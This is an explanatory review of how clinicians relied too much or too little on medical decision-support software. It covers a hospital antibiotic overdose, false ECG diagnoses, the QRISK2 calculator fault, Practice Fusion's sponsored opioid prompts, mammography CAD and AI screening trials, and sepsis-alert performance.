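Researchers do not plant errors in real patient care, so the evidence comes from people who investigated afterwards: a physician writing about his own hospital, researchers who reread old electrocardiograms, a medical regulator and American prosecutors. Their records show consequences for real patients, which test cases cannot. They are weaker evidence of how much clinicians trusted the software, because an investigator seldom knows what the clinician would have decided without it.

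The four main cases all involve rule-based systems, and none used a neural network or an LLM. Programmers had written the dose checks, the electrocardiogram criteria and the opioid prompts as explicit rules. The heart-risk calculator used a fixed formula that researchers had fitted to patient data, but the fault lay in the rules that supplied its inputs.

### The antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

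In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was admitted to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. That evening he was due to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, but he took 38½. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, made the case central to his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber retells how the error began. A pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her first order so that the dose would be 160 mg. The order form accepted either a total dose in milligrams or a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept the unit from the previous entry, which was per kilogram. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the form recorded 160 mg per kilogram. Since one tablet contains 160 mg, the order came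 to one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed.

In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter recalls that the software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the overdose, and that both clicked out of the alerts. Colleagues had advised the doctor, a resident, to ignore them, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The pharmacist was supposed to be a separate safeguard. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that no order could go straight from the doctor's signature to the nurse. But this pharmacist had just asked for an order of 160, so the number may have looked right to him whatever unit followed it.

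A robot then packed the tablets. Skeptical Scalpel's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) points out that a person counting them out would probably have questioned the order. The nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward, did have doubts. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes how she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the barcode on the first tablet instead. The screen confirmed a dose of 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. He had no reason to object, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

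The staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling. He had a grand mal seizure and later recovered.

The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) only partly explains the overdose when it says that every professional carried out the dose the record displayed. The same record system had also displayed two correct warnings. The resident and the pharmacist relied too little on those warnings, and the nurse relied too much on the order. The scan that reassured her could not detect an error in the order, because it only checks that the tablet matches the order.

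*The Nurse*, another chapter of the book, presents her decision as automation bias. Her case supports that interpretation better than most, because she noticed evidence against the order and found a way to explain it. But she also had good reason to think that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the dose. She may have trusted them more than the computer, and the record is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of trust. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised the same difficulty about the trial of flawed LLM advice.

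Wachter proposes better design as the remedy. In an interview on the hospital's website, UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says that medical vendors must involve clinicians much more than they have. He describes how Boeing's engineers sat behind pilots for thousands of hours of testing before releasing a cockpit computer. An engineer who had watched residents correct their orders might well have noticed that the unit carried over. Wachter considers patients far safer with computers than without them, and he does not want hospitals to return to paper.

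### Atrial fibrillation left uncorrected

The overdose is a single event, so it cannot show how often clinicians let a wrong output stand. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) counted cases out of a known total. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which lower the risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis exposes a patient to the risk of bleeding without the benefit.

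Bogun and colleagues reread 2,298 electrocardiograms, from 1,085 patients, on which software had diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The software was wrong on 442 tracings (19%), from 382 patients (35%). The researchers reviewed those patients' medical records. In 92 of the 382 (24%), the physician who had ordered the test had not corrected the diagnosis, according to the abstract as reprinted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, a teaching site. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary further tests.

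Physicians therefore caught about three quarters of the false diagnoses. If they had accepted every printout, 35% of the patients in the study would have been left with a false diagnosis, but 8.5% were. The residents in Tsai's experiment caught a much smaller share, but the comparison is rough because Tsai tested several kinds of error and the physicians in Bogun's study knew their patients.

The 92 cases show that wrong diagnoses went uncorrected and that patients had unnecessary treatment, but not that the printout caused every mistake. Some of the 92 physicians would presumably have misread the tracing unaided, as some of Tsai's residents did, and others may never have looked at it. Often, one physician orders the electrocardiogram and another later corrects the software's reading. The first may start treatment before the correction arrives, or may leave the checking to the second. The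 file shows the same uncorrected diagnosis in each case.

Bogun and colleagues started from tracings that the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so they could find false positives but not cases the software had missed. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, avoided this limit by collecting 10,279 electrocardiograms of all kinds and having two cardiologists reread them.

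Bogun and colleagues proposed teaching physicians to read these rhythms better. That remedy suits an error the physician can see on the tracing, but it would not have helped in the next case.

### The QRISK2 fault in England

The QRISK2 calculator estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. General practitioners (GPs) in England used it for decisions such as whether to offer a statin, which national guidance at the time recommended at a risk of 10% or more. SystmOne, a patient records system made by TPP, included a version of the calculator that could take its inputs automatically from the patient's record. This required translating the diagnosis codes in the record into the calculator's inputs.

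In April 2016 TPP found errors in this translation. David Geddes, head of primary care commissioning at NHS England, told practices in a letter that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate. The formula itself was sound, so a GP who cleared the fields and typed in the patient's details, or used the public online version, got the right score. But if the code for kidney disease, for example, did not reach the calculator, the patient would get the score of a healthier person.

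A GP had little chance of noticing this, because a risk of 8% looks plausible even when it should have been 12%. To find the fault, the GP would have had to compare the filled-in fields with the record, or enter everything by hand and lose the time that the automatic version saved. Practices also used the scores to search their records for patients at high risk. A patient with a falsely low score would not appear in the results, leading to an error of omission in which no clinician saw a score to question.

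The response took about six weeks. Management in Practice reported that TPP told the national body for health information about the fault, and that the MHRA, Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, heard of it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. TPP then disabled the calculator on the regulator's instructions and directed GPs to the online version, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. The company had corrected the fault by 10 June. Practice Index's *Software glitch raises statin doubts* reported that about 2,500 practices had received lists of some 20 patients each, or 50,000 people. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gave a much higher figure.

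Both figures are counts of people whose scores may have been wrong, not of people harmed. The MHRA said that scores could have been too high or too low and that the overall risk to patients was low. Some people may have taken a statin they did not need, and others may have gone without one that would have prevented a heart attack. Either group is very hard to identify afterwards, because most people at 12% risk have no heart attack within ten years even without a statin.

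The QRISK2 records prove that the software was faulty but provide almost no evidence about whether GPs trusted it too much. Nobody recorded what each GP thought of a patient's risk before seeing the score, and accepting an established calculator's result is not obviously a mistake. The delay in finding the fault is more informative. Despite routine use in many practices, the fault went undiscovered for seven years after the first affected scores, until the supplier found it, so a hospital or practice should not assume that its clinicians will notice when a score is wrong.

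### Practice Fusion's opioid prompts

The errors in San Francisco and England were accidents, but Practice Fusion, an American supplier of electronic health records, designed its prompts to change what doctors prescribed because a drug company paid for them. The US Department of Justice's January 2020 settlement announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, separates what the company admitted from what the government only alleged.

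According to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked for and received nearly $1 million in kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer, referred to as "Pharma Co. X". In return, it built a prompt about pain meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the prompt and influenced its design. Practice Fusion promoted the arrangement to the manufacturer as a good investment.

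The civil part of the settlement covered thirteen other sponsored arrangements. The government alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind the prompts and the criteria for showing each prompt, and had sometimes drafted the wording. It also alleged that the prompts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. No court ruled on these claims.

A doctor who saw the pain prompt could still ask whether an opioid suited the patient, but nothing in the patient's record showed her that a marketing department had helped decide when the prompt would appear. Outside certification of the software did not protect against this either, because it covered functions such as exporting patients' data. The government alleged that Practice Fusion had deceived the certifiers about even those functions.

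According to the announcement, doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after seeing sponsored prompts. This is weak evidence of over-reliance, because some of those patients would have received the same drug anyway. Measuring the prompts' influence would require comparing similar patients whose doctors did and did not see them. The announcement contains no such comparison and gives no patient outcomes. It shows that the company set out to influence prescribing and that doctors saw prompts designed with the drug companies' help, but not how many prescriptions changed as a result.

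Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, and to publish documents about its conduct. It also had to hire an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored prompt before release.

### Cases with newer AI

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2025) reports a case in London in which Annie, a generative tool from Anima Health, produced a summary for a patient's record. The summary wrongly said that he had diabetes and suspected heart disease, and it included an invented hospital address. He then received an invitation to a diabetes screening appointment. He realised that something was wrong when he saw the notes.

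The direct harm was small, but a false diagnosis in a record can lead to further errors. A calculator that takes its inputs from the record, as SystmOne's did, would count the diabetes and overstate his risk of heart disease. False text entered the record and had consequences, but the case does not show that a clinician read the summary and believed it, since a screening service can invite everyone with a recorded diagnosis without anyone examining the individual patient.

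More serious claims concern TruDi, a system with machine-learning features that helps surgeons locate their instruments during sinus operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a Texas lawsuit by a woman who had a stroke after such an operation. She alleges that the system misdirected her surgeon and that this led to the injury of an artery to her brain. Her lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. These are still only allegations, but if the court accepts them, the case would be a clear example of a clinician following wrong output.

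### What each person could check

| Case | Could the user check the output? | Was there an independent source? | Did one checker rely on another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic overdose | Yes, the number of tablets was implausible | Yes, the dose alerts | Probably, the nurse on the doctor and pharmacist |
| False atrial fibrillation | Yes, by reading the tracing | Yes, the tracing and often a second physician | Possibly |
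| QRISK2 | Only by checking or re-entering the inputs | Yes, the online version | Practices relied on the supplier |
| Practice Fusion | The advice, but not who had shaped it | Yes, independent guidelines | No reviewer of sponsored prompts until the settlement required one |
| London summary | Yes, by asking the patient | Yes, the patient | Unknown |

An independent source existed in every case, but clinicians had more reason to check it in some cases than in others. The nurse in San Francisco could see that 39 tablets was a lot, and a physician with an electrocardiogram had the tracing in front of her. A GP with a plausible score had no particular reason to open the online calculator, and a doctor who saw the pain prompt had no reason to suspect a sponsor. More sceptical clinicians might have prevented some of the harm in the first two cases, but in the other two someone had to examine the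 software itself.

The overdose also shows why several checks may protect a patient less than expected. Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one wrong dose in ten. If they judge independently, one wrong dose in 1,000 reaches the patient, but if the pharmacist and the nurse accept whatever the doctor has signed, one in ten does. The packing robot and the barcode do not improve either figure, because neither checks whether the order is right. In San Francisco, the dose alerts were the only check that did not depend on anyone's assumptions about the order, and the resident's colleagues had advised her to ignore them.

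All these cases became known because something went wrong, and only Bogun's study also counted the errors that clinicians caught. Successful objections are rarely recorded, but an entry in the AI Incident Database (2026), based on an article in Scientific American, describes one at a hospital in Nevada. An AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had led to a plan to give a patient fluids. A nurse objected that fluids could dangerously overload this patient, and a physician stepped in and ordered a different treatment. The San Francisco nurse also had a doubt, but only that the dose seemed large, and the colleague she thought of asking was busy.

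## Missing what the aid leaves unmarked in breast screening

Errors of omission are usually hard to trace because a missing mark leaves nothing in the record to investigate. Breast screening is an exception, because a cancer that a reader misses often comes to light at or before the next screening. Researchers can link interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds, to the earlier mammograms and count the misses. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening.

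### How a missing mark can mislead

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible signs of cancer, such as calcium deposits and masses, on a digital mammogram. The reader should examine the mammogram first, then look at the marks and return to any spot she may have overlooked. The marks are meant only to prevent oversights, not to help her decide whether a spot she has already found is cancer, so the lack of a mark should not reassure her about it.

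*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that in earlier evaluations, a widely used product called R2 ImageChecker marked around 90% of cancers and placed about two marks on each woman's mammograms. If five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, a reader sees about 2,000 marks per 1,000 women, nearly all of them false, but only about one unmarked cancer per 2,000 women. She therefore learns quickly that most marks mean nothing, but very slowly learns what the software misses.

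A missing mark could cause an error in three ways. The reader may stop searching sooner because she expects the software to catch what she overlooks. She may notice a faint spot and dismiss it because it has no mark, or false marks elsewhere may draw her attention away from it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) cites a large reader study by Taplin in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. That result fits all three explanations.

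Each of these habits is hard to correct because cancer is rare. A reader who searches less carefully is still right about almost every woman, and may not learn of a missed cancer for a year or more. *The message matters*, a study of searches in which cancers are rare, summarises earlier experiments that found the same pattern. People missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but when it didn't, they missed more than they would have without it.

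Readers also seem to treat positive and negative results differently. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from the software's result for a mammogram. They took its false-alarm rate into account when the result was positive but not when it was negative. Ignoring that rate after a negative result has little effect on the accuracy of their estimates, because the chance of cancer then depends mainly on how many cancers the software misses.

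### The same aid helped some readers and hindered others

Alberdi and colleagues began with a British trial of ImageChecker in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software's marks. The trial had found no significant average effect, but the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. They therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly and had either left the other 20 unmarked or marked only the wrong area. To keep readers from noticing the change, they matched the number of cases and the rate of false marks to the earlier trial.

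Twenty readers who saw the software's marks recalled only 52% of the cancers for further tests. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the marks, to test whether the cancers were just hard to see. They recalled significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those the software had failed to mark correctly.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so a difference in skill could explain part of the gap. But the better-qualified group would then have to be the less skilled one, since 12 of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. A more serious limit, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, is that the researchers set the error rate far above that of normal use, with the software failing on two thirds of the cancers.

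Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the original trial to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out to give its average of no effect. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the marks. They scored each reader's discriminating ability as the share of cancers she recalled without the marks minus the share of healthy women she recalled. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used regression to estimate how the marks changed the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer.

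For the 44 less discriminating readers, the marks raised sensitivity, the share of cancers recalled, by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct recalls in 1,980 readings. For the six most discriminating readers, sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct recalls in 90 readings.

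The formula for assisted accuracy suggests why the best readers might lose the most from using the software. The software correctly marked most of the easier cancers, which could help weaker readers who had overlooked them. It failed on most of the harder ones. Weaker readers tended to miss those anyway and had little to lose, but the best readers found more of them unaided, and the software could lead them to change a correct decision.

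The evidence for harm is still thin. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing the results. The six best readers ranked highest partly through good luck in the session without marks, so they would probably have done somewhat worse in any second session. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with sensitivity (p = 0.08), but a nonsignificant result from only 50 readers is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

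### CAD in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. By 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used the software for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues, who give this history, estimate that CAD costs more than $400 million a year.

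Joshua Fenton's team made two large comparisons of screening with and without the software. The first, from 2007, used the records of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during the study. The second, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), covered 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states, according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*. The 2011 findings in the table come from Yee (2011), *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. Lehman and colleagues studied 323,973 women whose mammograms were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

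| Comparison | Screening mammograms | Sensitivity without and with CAD | Specificity without and with CAD | Recall without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, 2007 | 429,345, from 1998 to 2002 | 80.4% and 84.0% | 90.2% and 87.2% | 10.1% and 13.2% |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | Over 1.6 million on film, from 1998 to 2006 | Similar for invasive cancer | Significantly lower with CAD | More unnecessary recalls with CAD |
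| Lehman and colleagues | 625,625 digital, from 2003 to 2009 | 87.3% and 85.3% | 91.4% and 91.6% | 9.1% and 8.7% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. The 2007 percentages compare the seven adopting facilities before and after they installed the software. Specificity clearly fell, but the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The facilities found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both before and after installation, while biopsies rose by a fifth. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer found.

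By the time of Lehman's study, the extra recalls had disappeared, but CAD still showed no benefit. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result.

Lehman's data on 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD bear directly on omission. The radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Comparing each radiologist with herself removes differences in skill, but radiologists often used CAD at one site and not at another, so the women screened and the working conditions may have differed. The sensitivity without CAD also rests on 45,990 mammograms, which would include only about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

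Small gains and losses in sensitivity can easily cancel out. Suppose a radiologist finds 87% of cancers unaided and the software marks 90% of them, with independent errors. If she accepts a fifth of the correct marks on cancers she had missed, her sensitivity rises by 2.3 points. If she then overlooks a quarter of the unmarked cancers she would have found alone, it falls by 2.2 points. The deployment studies are compatible with this account, but equally compatible with radiologists having paid almost no attention to the marks.

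### Why the early studies promised more

Much of the early support for CAD came from laboratory studies of its standalone accuracy, meaning how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. Lehman and colleagues point out that this accuracy did not carry over to the number of cancers found in practice. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help a radiologist find one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to act on that one mark while dismissing between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones.

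Studies with readers had a different weakness, because they included so many cancers that the extra false recalls looked few. In the 2003 study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, of which 31 were interval cancers. CAD had a real benefit in this test, raising the share of cancers identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, but it also raised the share of other women recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. That meant about two more false recalls for each additional cancer found. If only five women in 1,000 had cancer, the same changes would produce about 140 false recalls for each additional cancer, close to the 157 that Fenton's team estimated from practice.

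Some clinical studies had radiologists judge each mammogram before and after seeing the marks. This design counts the extra cancers found because of the marks, but largely misses errors of omission, where a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the aid didn't mark it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Fenton and colleagues suggested that radiologists in everyday practice follow the instructions for CAD less strictly than those in trials. A radiologist who looks at the marks first has no independent search to rely on if CAD misses a cancer.

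In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare's payment for CAD and to hold back broad investment in new medical technology until large studies had shown its benefit in practice.

### How newer AI divides the reading

Current systems use neural networks trained on large collections of mammograms. The main European studies tested them in programmes where two radiologists normally read every mammogram independently, so one could catch a cancer the other missed. Most of the older American comparisons lacked this second reading. Software that only marks mammograms may mislead a reader with a misplaced mark. When software decides how many people read a mammogram, a falsely low score can remove the second reader as well as mislead the first.

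The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

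*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no significant increase in false positives, and that radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do. If the 44.2% counts readings, about 88% of the women in the AI group had a single reader. Sánchez summarises an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

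The interval-cancer results followed in 2026 and showed a 12% lower rate with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This difference could be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to show that AI was no worse, not that it was better. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

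The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit, because any additional cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have made the woman ill. German double reading found about 71% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If Swedish double reading did as well, there would be about two interval cancers per 1,000 women without AI, and a 12% fall would prevent about 0.25 per 1,000. The AI group had 1.4 extra detections per 1,000, so most of these cancers would probably not have become apparent before the next screening. Most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but only later screening rounds can show how many would have become dangerous.

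In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. Vara's software tagged more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to reconsider. The remaining examinations carried no tag or alert.

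Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis and weight the data by the AI's prediction and by who had read the images. Before weighting, recall was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and the gain in detection was 0.4 per 1,000 instead of 1.0. A check with a simulated placebo left almost no difference between the groups, which supports the weighting, but a randomised trial would not have needed weighting. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

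The safety net avoids the many false marks that older CAD produced. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. The alert appears only after the radiologist has made a judgement, so it cannot directly narrow her first search, but she may search less thoroughly because she knows the safety net is there.

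Of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 in PRAIM, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. This was also a concern with older CAD, which in Lehman's study raised detection of the condition from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000 without raising detection of invasive cancer.

### Examinations labelled low risk

A "normal" tag or a low score makes explicit what older aids conveyed only by leaving an image unmarked, and the radiologist may see it before she looks at the image. The tag or score is usually right, but not always for the cancers that matter most for omission errors. In the Norwegian screening data behind *Performance across different versions*, the Transpara version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% would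 have gone to a single reader.

Interval cancers did not increase in MASAI, which largely allays the fear that such a system would miss many more cancers overall. The results cannot show whether radiologists became less careful with low-scoring examinations, because better detection in other examinations could offset any cancers they missed. To find out, researchers would have to randomly hide the scores of some low-scoring examinations and compare what radiologists found with and without the scores.

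PRAIM allows an imperfect version of that comparison. The software rated every examination but showed its output only in the AI viewer. The rates below are calculated from the study's unadjusted counts.

| Examinations the AI rated normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by several radiologists, per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
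| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 20. But careless reading should also have reduced recalls, which were slightly more frequent in the AI group, so differences between the radiologists or the women may explain the gap. Some radiologists in the other group may also have seen the tag before they switched viewers, and in 59% of the AI group one of the two readers worked without AI, which would hide some of the harm from a misleading tag.

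Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, but this difference does not establish whether the tag made them less careful. Easy mammograms take less time anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without AI. The viewer could also present the tagged examinations one after another for faster reading. A radiologist who works through such a list will find a cancer about once in 7,700 examinations, so she has even fewer chances than in ordinary screening to notice that her attention has slipped.

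Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall of 16 cancers, the 204 found with the safety net would outweigh it. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the tagged examinations, detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall 15% lower. But this calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found. Those that both the software and the radiologists missed will appear later as interval cancers, which the researchers plan to examine after two to three years of follow-up.

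## Ignored alerts and hospital warning scores

About one in 11 of PRAIM's safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Many alerts on hospital wards and in prescribing systems are less useful, and clinicians override (dismiss) most of them. An override is justified when the alert is false, since it spares the patient a needless change of treatment, but overriding a true alert means missing a warning, which is a form of under-reliance.

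### Justified overrides and missed warnings

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs that may be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%). Reviewers examined the records behind 289 overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. Most of these 85 involved patients whose kidney function had fallen below the drug's limit only temporarily. A rule that compares the latest blood result with a fixed limit raises an alert for these patients even though a doctor who knows them can see that the dip will pass.

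*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports almost the opposite. Reviewers examined 382 medication alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Physicians had overridden 200 of the alerts, and at least 172 of those overrides (86%) were justified. At least 154 of the 182 alerts they had not overridden were also irrelevant. The researchers deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the 7.3% does not describe prescribing alerts in general.

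It is therefore hard to tell from an override rate alone whether clinicians ignore good warnings. A hospital needs separate override rates for false and true alerts. A clinician who overrides 90% of false alerts and 10% of true ones is judging them well, while one who overrides 90% of both is probably not reading them. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many unhelpful alerts, should lead clinicians to override a larger share of true alerts.

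The kidney-drug study offers weak evidence of alert fatigue. The 40 prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who had received fewer. But a doctor who treats many people with long-standing kidney disease will get more alerts and may also have better reasons to override them. Reviewers rated the overrides by prescribers who overrode alerts most often as only slightly less appropriate than those by other prescribers.

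### How many alerts it takes to find one case

In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores against what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They counted a stay as flagged if the score ever reached 6. The figures below are calculated from the totals they report.

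| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It left 29,775 of the 35,903 others unflagged, a specificity of 83%. Neither figure tells a nurse how likely it is that the flagged patient in front of her has sepsis. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), which also depends on how common sepsis is. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, s the sensitivity and q the specificity, then

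PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In 1,000 Michigan hospital stays, about 66 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 22 of them. It also flagged 159 of the other 934 patients (17%). Of the 181 flagged patients, 22 had sepsis, so the PPV was 12%, and a clinician had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. On a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 4%, or about 26 flagged patients for each case found.

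Even a correct flag is of little use if the patient's doctors have already recognised the sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics on time. Clinicians would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late, which would take more than three hours at five minutes per patient.

One reason may be that the model drew on doctors' suspicions. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, puts the model's performance at 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably areas under the curve, which measure how often a model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without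 it. Guessing would achieve 50%. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

Wong and colleagues measured an area under the curve of 0.63, well below Epic's own figure, partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis began. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations of the same model with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

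According to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, Epic replied that a higher cut-off, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher cut-off would reduce the number of alerts, but the model would still miss all 1,709 cases that it missed at the lower one.

### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different method, an ensemble of decision trees, and that hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, the study set a cut-off at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

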